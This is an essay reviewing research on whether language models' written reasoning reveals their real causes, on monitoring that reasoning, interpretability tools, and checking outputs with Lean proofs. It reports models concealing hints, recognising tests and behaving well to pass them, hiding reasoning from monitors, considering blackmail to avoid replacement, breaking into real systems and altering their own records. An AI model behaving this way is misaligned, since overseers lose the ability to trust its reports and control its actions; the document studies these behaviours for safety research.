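Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) began this line of work in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they hinted at the answer by rearranging the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always (A). One question was whether it is plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without the pattern, the model correctly reasoned that players do shoot from outside the 18-yard box. When the pattern was present and option (A) was "implausible", the model wrote that "the eighteen" probably referred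 to American football or golf, and chose (A).

Such biases lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations of answers that followed the bias, and only one mentioned the bias.

Developers had not yet trained those models to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that did have this training. They used six kinds of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A and metadata that contained the answer.

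Models also change their answers at random, so the researchers had to correct for switches that the hint didn't cause. Suppose they add hints to 1,000 four-option questions (these numbers are invented). The model switches to the hinted option 200 times, and to the two remaining options 20 times each. About 20 of the 200 switches were therefore probably random, which leaves 180. If the model mentions the hint in 45 cases, its disclosure rate is 45/180, or 25%.

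Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed hints in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When the hint involved something improper, such as information from unauthorised access, the rates were 20% and 29%. Both models disclosed hints less often on harder questions. Reasoning that omitted a hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving hints out to be brief. Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks raised the disclosure rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on an easier set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

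These rates may make written reasoning look worse than it is, since a model can copy a letter from a hint without writing out any steps. In August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with hints that took some work to use. When a hint was too complicated for a model to use without writing, the model almost always wrote out how it used the hint. Models are therefore most likely to leave out a cause when it is simple. They may also leave out a user's opinion or a stereotype, since these can sway an answer without any calculation.

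### Which sentences change the outcome

In the hint experiments, researchers have to plant the cause they test for. To study ordinary reasoning, they can rerun the model from different points in its written reasoning and see where the outcome changes.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested how much each sentence of a model's reasoning affects its answer, using a 14-billion-parameter model and difficult mathematics problems. For each sentence, they had the model write 100 replacements and continue each one to an answer. They then compared the answers reached with the original sentence to those reached with replacements that meant something different. If 80% of continuations are right with the sentence and 30% without it, the sentence matters a great deal. If both figures are about 80%, the model would usually have reached the right answer without it.

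In one problem, a model had to work out how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first arrived at 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary, and the initial zero doesn't count. The model then wrote a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal instead, which led it to the correct answer, 19.

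According to Hu and colleagues' summary of the study, the most influential sentences were generally those that made a plan or dealt with uncertainty. This makes sense, because a model can usually redo a lost line of arithmetic, but a new plan changes what it calculates next.

When researchers delete an idea from a model's written reasoning and resample the rest, the idea often returns a few sentences later in other words. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept resampling until it did not return. One case was a test scenario in which an agent considers blackmail to avoid being replaced. Its sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it went through with the blackmail, although a reader would naturally take them for the motive.

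They also returned to cases where a model uses a hint but doesn't mention it. They copied part of the reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The longer the copied part, the more often the model reached the hinted answer. The hint had apparently biased many small choices in the reasoning, so the text helped produce the answer, but no single sentence revealed the hint's influence.

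*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that models mostly recover when someone alters their reasoning midway, though less efficiently. The text can still matter when a model recovers, because a model that notices an inserted error and corrects it is using the text. Macar and colleagues also found that edits the model would not have written itself have smaller and less stable effects than resampled sentences.

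Resampling takes a lot of compute. A chain of 150 sentences requires 15,000 continuations, and an agent's transcript can be far longer than the chain. Resampling shows which sentence changed the outcome, but not why the model wrote it.

### The argument that reasoning takes place in the activations

Some researchers think studying the text is the wrong way to find out how a model reasons. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, distinguishes three explanations of why models do better when they write out steps. The content of the steps may cause the improvement. The steps may just give the model more computation before it answers, whatever they contain. Or the reasoning may consist of a series of internal states, which the text reflects only in part.

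Written reasoning may help by giving the model more computation. On certain tasks, models kept much of the benefit when researchers replaced the intermediate steps with meaningless filler. But Wang argues that extra computation can't be the full explanation, because particular internal states have particular effects. In some studies, researchers could predict from the activations whether an answer would be right before the model had written the relevant steps, so they could stop it early with little or no loss of accuracy. In others, strengthening a few features improved accuracy without any written reasoning, and in larger models the gain approached that from a full chain of thought. Researchers have also built models whose intermediate steps are vectors instead of words, and these did better than models that reason in words on tasks that require backtracking.

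Wang concludes that researchers should study models' internal states by default, but presents this as a working hypothesis that could be wrong. Many of the supporting experiments didn't hold the amount of computation constant. A decisive experiment would change the meaning of a written step without changing its length, and compare the effect with that of an equally large change to the activations.

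However, the text is part of the reasoning if the answer has to be derived from it, for instance because a separate program executes the steps the model writes. Defenders of written reasoning argue that hard problems create much the same situation in ordinary models, because the number of layers is fixed and any calculation that takes more steps in sequence than there are layers depends on the text.

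In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), researchers at several companies and institutes, base a safety proposal on this dependence. They recommend reading models' reasoning for signs of intent to misbehave. They call the opportunity to monitor reasoning this way imperfect and possibly fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

The two sides disagree less than the title of Wang's paper suggests. Wang is right that the text can't be the whole process, because each token comes from the activations. But a long calculation has to go through the text, so the text is part of the process. Researchers still don't know how much a model can do between one written step and the next, or whether the steps it writes will stay readable.

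### Measuring monitorability

For safety, a monitor (a person or another model that reads the transcript) only has to notice when something is wrong, which doesn't require a full explanation. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. If an agent writes "I'll just delete the failing test", a monitor can catch it even if nobody knows why the model chose to do that.

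OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that monitors that read the reasoning can be far more effective than ones that see only actions and outputs. The company scores them with a measure called g-mean², which *Monitoring monitorability* defines as

g-mean² = (true positive rate) × (true negative rate)

A monitor's g-mean² is its true positive rate (the share of bad cases it flags) multiplied by its true negative rate (the share of harmless cases it leaves alone). A monitor that flags 90% of the bad cases and 20% of the harmless ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Flagging everything scores zero, and flipping a coin scores 0.25. Multiplying the rates keeps a monitor from scoring well just because bad behaviour is rare. If only 1% of cases are bad, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time but scores zero. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released the code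 for this measure and most of OpenAI's test data in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so others can check how monitorable their own models are.

A high score can still depend on which bad behaviours the test includes and how good the monitor is, so researchers also track two abilities that would make a model's reasoning less useful to any monitor. One is the ability to solve hard problems without writing out any reasoning. The other is controllability, the ability to follow instructions about what its reasoning should contain or leave out.

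### The trend in 2026

Both abilities rose sharply with GPT-6 Astra. AISI rates mathematics problems by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on AISI's findings, Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes without writing out steps, while no model tested earlier had got past about six minutes.

The estimate is uncertain. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the model's system card, gives an earlier figure of about 30 minutes and reports AISI's warning that contamination might have inflated it. Testing time was also short. But the commentary puts the figure expected from Astra's general ability at only five to nine minutes, so contamination would have to account for a large part of the result to bring it back in line with the trend.

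OpenAI measured controllability on reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Longer reasoning is harder to control. If Astra's slips were independent, a success rate of 60.9% over 1,000 tokens would fall to 0.7% over 10,000. Real slips may well cluster, which would make the drop smaller, but 凤凰网 reports that recent models still struggle to follow such an instruction over tens of thousands of words. However, Astra tends to write less than Sol, so more of its reasoning is short enough to control.

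OpenAI concluded that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's because Astra has more control over its reasoning on simpler tasks and writes out fewer steps. Astra still seems to have trouble concealing the reasoning that complex tasks require, and OpenAI has seen no sign of it hiding reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. According to 凤凰网, Google also considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessor.

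In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 interviews with experts, warned that oversight might erode. By December AISI had results from its own tests of new models, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. When testers instructed models to avoid detection, recent models succeeded more often than earlier ones, though monitoring still worked well where misbehaviour was hard to hide or took long reasoning.

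Those tests measure what models can do when asked. AISI has no figures on how often models do such things in ordinary use, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules overall. A model's reasoning in a test may also differ from its reasoning elsewhere. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

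Forty minutes is short compared with the working week that Astra can manage with tools and written reasoning. The two figures come from different tasks and different people, but a ratio of about 60 suggests that most long tasks still depend on a lot of writing. It is less clear that the important part of such a task does. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects to OpenAI's suggestion that the risk is largely limited to tasks the model can do without written reasoning. A week-long task may need thousands of written steps and still depend on one decision simple enough to make without writing anything, such as whether to report a failed experiment.

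### What training does to legible reasoning

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports on what causes these changes. A base model with lower perplexity can solve more problems without written steps, and some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more intelligent.

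The effect of perplexity is plausible, because a model that predicts the next token better has to do more within each pass through its layers. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence and finds a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without written reasoning. Newer models differ in many other ways, so the correlation can't prove that perplexity is the cause. If it is, the rapid fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 made its models harder to oversee. That would also complicate Kaplan's objection that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, because lowering the loss would make oversight harder too.

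The number of layers limits how many steps a model can take in sequence before it writes a token. A design called recurrent depth raises that limit by running some of the layers several times for each token. A 93-layer model that ran every layer twice could take 186 steps in sequence before it had to write anything. For a related reason, Zhang and colleagues' small model became much better at combining two facts when it ran the same four layers twice.

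The Information reported in September that a new technique had improved Astra's performance and might have made its reasoning less transparent. According to Mills (2026) in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI disputes this and says it didn't intend Astra to write out less of its reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* says Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth, which OpenAI believes has had little effect so far. The commentary expresses doubt that greater ability explains the rest of the decline in transparency, which was larger than the earlier trend implied and was concentrated in tests where the reasoning could count against the model. OpenAI could settle much of this by training two otherwise identical models, one with recurrent depth and one without, and publishing the difference.

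The evidence on how reinforcement learning affects controllability is mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI found that controllability rose with a model's size but fell quickly with more training after pretraining and with longer thinking. By November, it had found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, and Astra's rose during training. Both findings can be true if the effect depends on what the training rewards. In that case, the amount of reinforcement learning alone is not enough to predict how legible a model's reasoning will be.

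Most researchers agree that developers shouldn't reward or punish a model's reasoning for how it looks. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried punishing it in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They penalised a model whenever a monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. With a strong penalty, the model kept cheating but revealed less about it. Critics of Goodfire's method fear that the same could happen with activations.

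Developers have also exposed reasoning to this kind of pressure by mistake. OpenAI admitted that in some training runs, the models that scored attempts could see the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences, and notes that Anthropic had made the same mistake with Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that this might be why Claude models used to have more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models. That is a guess, because the companies' models differ in many other ways.

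Leaving the reasoning alone may make it harder to read. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) recounts a podcast with Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Schoen, who reads large amounts of OpenAI models' reasoning, described words such as "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" becoming far more common during training than in normal English. Schoen estimated that these words had roughly their usual meaning about a third of the time, and that the rest of the time their meaning was too vague to determine. The explanation offered was that nothing in training pushes the reasoning towards standard English. Developers therefore have to weigh this problem against the risk that putting pressure on the reasoning will make it less honest.

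Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a way around this. They add a stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor or labelled examples of bad behaviour. The measure is mutual information:

I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

H is the uncertainty about the output. If a model refuses half of all requests, H is one bit before anyone reads the reasoning. If someone who reads it can predict refusals with 90% accuracy, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning provides 0.53 bits of information about whether the model will refuse.

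Researchers deliberately made the reasoning of three models harder to monitor, for instance by compressing it, and the training then improved monitorability in all three. In models whose reasoning had not been altered this way, the training made unsafe responses easier to predict and the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

A chain of thought can help a reader predict an answer without revealing what caused it. For example, one that ends with "so I'll blame the database" lets a reader predict the answer perfectly, even if the model really gave that answer because of the user's boss. Researchers could test whether the method helps with this by running the hint experiment before and after the extra training and comparing the disclosure rates.

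*Monitoring monitorability* found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so developers can also make a model easier to monitor when they run it by letting it reason for longer. A smaller model that reasons for longer can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and it gives the monitor more to read. However, the developer pays for more tokens with every answer, and the advantage shrinks as small models learn to solve the same problems without writing out their reasoning.

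## Investigations of deployed models, and how research plans changed

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. To find out why, investigators could study the records of a few runs and the models themselves. Like medical case reports, their findings come from examining real events afterwards without a control group, so they can't establish how common the behaviour is. But each run lasted 10 to 34 hours, so it involved far longer chains of decisions than the experiments with hints or attribution graphs.

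### Whether Claude Mythos 5 knew its targets were real

In the tests, a model had to break into a practice target and find a piece of secret text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. If a model attacks a real company because it mistakes it for part of the exercise, the developer mainly has to fix the test, but the model itself needs fixing if it knows or ignores that the company is real.

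In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic treated the break-ins as closer to operational failures because the models had regularly written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew this judgment in its September assessment and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. By then it had also found a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

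In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results that the model had received from its tools, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In its written reasoning during the original run, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in about 1% of cases.

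Unlike the copies, the original model had a prompt that ruled out internet access, so it had a reason to doubt that the internet was real. Suppose it started with a 1% probability that the internet was real, and each result was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One result would raise the probability only to 2%, but ten independent results would raise it to 91%. The results aren't fully independent, because a very good simulation would produce all ten. But Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real or simulated.

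The investigators also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. The rate dropped to about 15% and was near zero when the model published the package. It rose again to about 40% after the software compacted the long transcript, which suggests that the accumulated text had been reinforcing the model's stated belief. The model also acknowledged possible harm more often (27% instead of 13%) when the investigators promised that no operator would read the answer.

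The most informative evidence came from editing the transcript and rerunning the model from that point. If Mythos 5 went ahead because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it more cautious. Adding signs of a real system just before the model committed to the plan raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, as it did without the edit. The model may still have thought a real target unlikely, though, since in one answer it put the probability at 5%. When a line in the tool output explicitly stated that the system was on the public internet, the model never used its original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

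A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when three of the model's turns came in between. The investigators think the model's tendency to continue what it was doing may also have biased how it interpreted new evidence.

### What the internal measurements added

Anthropic used two tools to look for beliefs that Mythos 5 had not written down. One was a natural-language autoencoder, described by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It is built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation vector into a paragraph of text, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from that text. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make the rebuilt vector as close as possible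 to the original, so the text has to carry information about the activations. But the training does not directly reward true statements, and the text sometimes contains made-up claims.

The other tool, the template lens, compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word in a large collection of text. It found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of tokens in sentences where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, and at 8.2% of tokens in similar control sentences. None of these sentences contained a written hedge.

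The autoencoder's descriptions contained a signal that the environment was real for 44 of the 234 actions in which the model had explicitly called it simulated. In one case, the model wrote about a simulated payment page while the description mentioned a real one. "Real" might only mean that the page had loaded properly. To interpret the 44 cases, we would need to know how often the autoencoder's descriptions include "real" when the model is in an actual simulation. Anthropic has since built simulated versions of the incident, so it could measure this.

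Anthropic considers the internal evidence inconclusive by itself and thinks it only weakly suggests that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The experiments with isolated evidence and edited transcripts would support the finding of biased reasoning even without the two tools. Whether the model was also insincere depends more on the internal evidence and remains open.

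### Different reasons for similar attacks

An unreleased research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It then attacked several outside systems, but stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. When investigators reran it from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases, so the original transcript alone could mislead a reader into thinking that the model stops once it knows the truth. Anthropic doesn't know whether the model's decisions to continue are independent. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100, but if its decisions are strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely.

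The autoencoder detected signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which this model said it wouldn't attack a real target but carried on anyway. It detected no reliable signs in answers where the model stopped, but this comparison may be weak because the model both refused and stopped in only 15 of its answers to the same question. If those 15 were the comparison group, we would expect to find no signs about half the time even if rationalisation were equally common in both groups.

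Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the two had nearly the same name and the company's site was reachable. Further evidence that the company was real reduced the share of reruns in which the model engaged with the target only from 69% to 67%. Its belief about whether it had permission mattered more. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share to 23%, where the model mostly read without changing anything, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero.

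Anthropic then searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Milder forms appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late in the process, so this training doesn't seem to have rewarded them directly. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were fake. They were right, so the test can't show what they would do if they mistook a real system for a fake one.

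Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When one of Anthropic's monitors could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When investigators removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Written reasoning usually helps monitors, but here it led the monitor to make the same mistake as the model, treating the actions as if they had no real consequences.

Investigators of another break-in that July used no evidence from the models' internals. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after its agents had escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to alter their own records, and METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR couldn't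 query the main model involved, and its 91-page report doesn't contain the words "activation" or "interpretability".

OpenAI says its current monitor of written reasoning would have triggered an alert more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running at the time. Henry sees this as a reason to use such monitoring, though he points out that a model's written reasoning is different from its internal computation. Anthropic's case suggests that access to the model's internals would have given METR some more leads, but probably not a conclusive answer. Rerunning the model from edited transcripts might have helped more.

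### Tests that models recognise

Evidence from inside models has changed conclusions more clearly before release than after it. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the model had become much better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action in order to pass.

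Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations that represented being in a test, and subtracted it while the model worked. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to about 8%, which showed that the original score was not reliable evidence of how the model would behave outside tests. The 8% is not an estimate of how often the released model misbehaves, since the edit changed the model and only partly removed its awareness of the test.

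Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests affected its behaviour, so the researchers could check their interpretation by changing the activations and measuring the effect on behaviour. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural-language autoencoders to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't write that it was. They supported these findings with other methods, including other interpretability tools and changes to the prompts. The audit shows that if a model's written reasoning expresses no suspicion of a test, that is weak evidence that the model believes the situation is real.

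Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that auditing agents with these autoencoders did better than agents without them at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, even when they couldn't search its training data. Karvonen and colleagues later found no benefit from the same kind of tool when predicting behaviour that nobody had planted. The difference may come from the task. A vague hint that something is wrong can help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for, but it is little help in predicting how one edit to a prompt will change an answer.

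### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change their plans

Google DeepMind used the Sonnet 4.5 case as its lead example in arguing for a different kind of interpretability research. In December 2025, its interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering and would work directly on problems that matter for safety. Nanda (2025) points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering had worked better in the Sonnet 4.5 case than more complex methods.

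The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. The team had spent much of 2024 making them reconstruct activations more accurately from a few features. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but the researchers realized in hindsight that nobody knew how much a smaller error helped, or what error would be small enough. They learned more from practical tests, such as the one on harmful requests in which linear probes did better.

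They now recommend choosing a "proxy task" for every project, a task with a measurable result that stands in for the real goal. They consider a task suitable if success at it would convince them that they had made progress towards the goal. By this standard, lowering reconstruction error was a poor choice, and making a model stop recognising tests is a better one because an auditor needs to be able to do that.

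*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes near-complete reverse engineering as still far out of reach, but doesn't rule out success with more time and investment. In an interview summarised by Wiblin, Nanda is more pessimistic, considering the field's most ambitious vision probably dead and seeing no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. It had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team has moved over the past year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing basic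 research on how models think and generalise.

Lindsey justifies the change mainly by arguing that tools that read activations are more urgently needed, whether or not they ever lead to a full explanation. Investigations such as the one into Mythos 5 often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Reading outputs and written reasoning may become less effective, because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models could without writing down its steps.

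Google DeepMind's reasons depend more on what earlier methods failed to achieve. Both teams could therefore be right to change their research plans even if full reverse engineering is possible. If it is, their decisions make it less likely to happen soon, because two of the best-equipped teams now spend less time on it.

### The case for full reverse engineering

One objection to the new approach is that important discoveries rarely come from planning for a practical benefit. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from small improvements. Both can be true of science as a whole, but a theory that takes ten years to develop will come too late if models become dangerous within two, so the choice of approach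 depends on how much time there is.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers who judge their work by practical tasks should either commit to understanding the machine or admit that they are only trying to improve a metric. It also warns that a tool that puts activations into words can invent the thoughts it is supposed to detect. The Mythos 5 investigation had this problem. Investigators had no explanation of the computation that led to the model's decision, so they could not use one to check whether the supposed doubts affected that decision. They had to rely on counting how often the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the surroundings were real.

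Some experts agree that little is known about how AI models work but differ on what to do next. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, writes that "we hardly understand how it works" and calls for a science of intelligence that combines physics, neuroscience and AI research. Nanda agrees that the gap in understanding is large, but concludes that researchers should look for uses that don't require closing it.

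AI agents could explain skills at a scale that people can't. If an agent could explain one skill in an hour, 1,000 agents running day and night would take less than three weeks to explain the 440,000 skills in the earlier estimate. Tigges and colleagues have already used agents to run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them.

The agents would still need a reliable way to find their mistakes. If 5% of the 440,000 explanations were wrong, there would be 22,000 errors, and a person checking 20 explanations a day would need 88 years to check the full set. Automatic checks, such as editing the model to test an explanation's prediction, can help. Developers could also train agents on these checks, but the agents might then learn to exploit loopholes in them, as coding agents do with test suites. Full automation therefore depends on working out how to score an explanation, a problem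 that has limited human researchers too.

### Slowing development until safety catches up

If research explaining how models work can't be sped up enough, developers can instead slow the growth of capabilities. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. In November, he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in companies. It would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the development of the most capable models.

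Embedded evaluators would have access similar to employees'. This could prevent the situation METR faced at OpenAI, as long as the company still has a working copy of the model. Amodei also writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well people can look inside it.

StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026) also reported the delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei says that no incident caused it. The stated condition was a higher standard of alignment and security, which a company might meet without understanding its models any better.

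Six weeks is also short compared with the 6 to 18 months in which Lindsey's team hopes to see results. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as The Information reported, they grow by about 30% in six weeks and 32-fold in 18 months. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that waited alone for interpretability research to mature could lose its entire lead. This is partly why Amodei wants legislation and coordination with China. He rejects a complete stop, which could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first.

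Mowshowitz criticises the second essay from the other side, saying it asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job but gives no argument for this. The objection matters for any plan to gain time, because a delay helps only if researchers can use it to solve the problem. Nanda's doubts about full reverse engineering suggest that more time might not produce a complete explanation of how models work, though it could still improve monitoring.

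A law that tied capability directly to understanding would need a way to measure both. Pretraining loss could measure capability, though Kaplan objects that it leaves out much of what makes models capable. For understanding, a regulator could set a practical requirement, such as telling deliberately sabotaged models from harmless ones. An auditor correctly sorted five versions of Sonnet 4.5 this way, but the sabotaged ones had not been trained to hide it. A company could meet the requirement and then train a model that hides sabotage well enough to pass.

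## Checking the output when the mechanism is unknown

Someone who needs a working program or a correct proof doesn't have to understand the model that wrote it if they can check the result independently. Developers already train models against such checks, and users can also use them to decide what to accept. How far they can trust the result depends on the check.

### Tests, reviewers and proofs

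The simplest check is to try the output on a sample of cases. If a program passes 1,000 random tests, we can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3% of inputs, since a program with a higher failure rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time. This holds only if the tests resemble what users will enter and the program doesn't pass them through loopholes.

Passing a sample of tests also can't rule out rare exceptions. The Riemann hypothesis is a 19th-century conjecture, related to how prime numbers are distributed, that certain zeros of a function all lie on a single line. According to *Levent Alpöge’s AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026), people had checked more than 12 trillion of these zeros and found every one on the line. Infinitely many remained unchecked, so the conjecture stayed open.

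Human reviewers can follow an argument that covers every case and still miss a mistake in it. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and three have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. Reviewers also need time. When Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November, written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. One person reading 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish them.

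A machine-checked proof also covers every case, but a program checks each step, so nobody has to read the whole argument. The proof guarantees that the stated theorem follows from the definitions and axioms, as long as the checking program works correctly.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer can check. It treats a theorem's statement as a type and a proof as a value of that type. Checking a proof then resembles checking that a program supplies a number where it needs a number. De Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, a set of slides by Lean's creator, contains a two-line example:

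```
def large : Nat := 38
theorem large_lt : 37 < large := by decide
```

The first line defines "large" as the natural number 38. The second states that 37 is less than "large", and "by decide" makes Lean construct a proof by working out the comparison. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks the proof. If the first line defined "large" as 36, the kernel would reject any attempt to prove the second.

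In the slides, this solves a challenge that leaves both the number and the proof blank. A model could find the solution by reasoning, copying or guessing, and the kernel would check it the same way. Users therefore have to trust the kernel and understand the statement, but they don't have to trust the model. But the statement requires only a number above 37, so a million would be as acceptable as 38. Someone who wanted the smallest such number would have to add that requirement to the statement.

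AI has made formal proofs much faster to produce. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that people needed about 20 work-years to formalise the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, in about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI generated in 11 days. A Lean proof must include every step, however trivial, and according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, people had expected the project to take years.

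### Whether the statement is the right one

Buzzard gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but isn't. It states that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any proof of it.

A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous, because a valid proof of the easier theorem can pass for a proof of the intended one. If the statement covered only n = 4, a case that Fermat proved, the kernel would accept a correct proof of that case. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily have assumed that it did.

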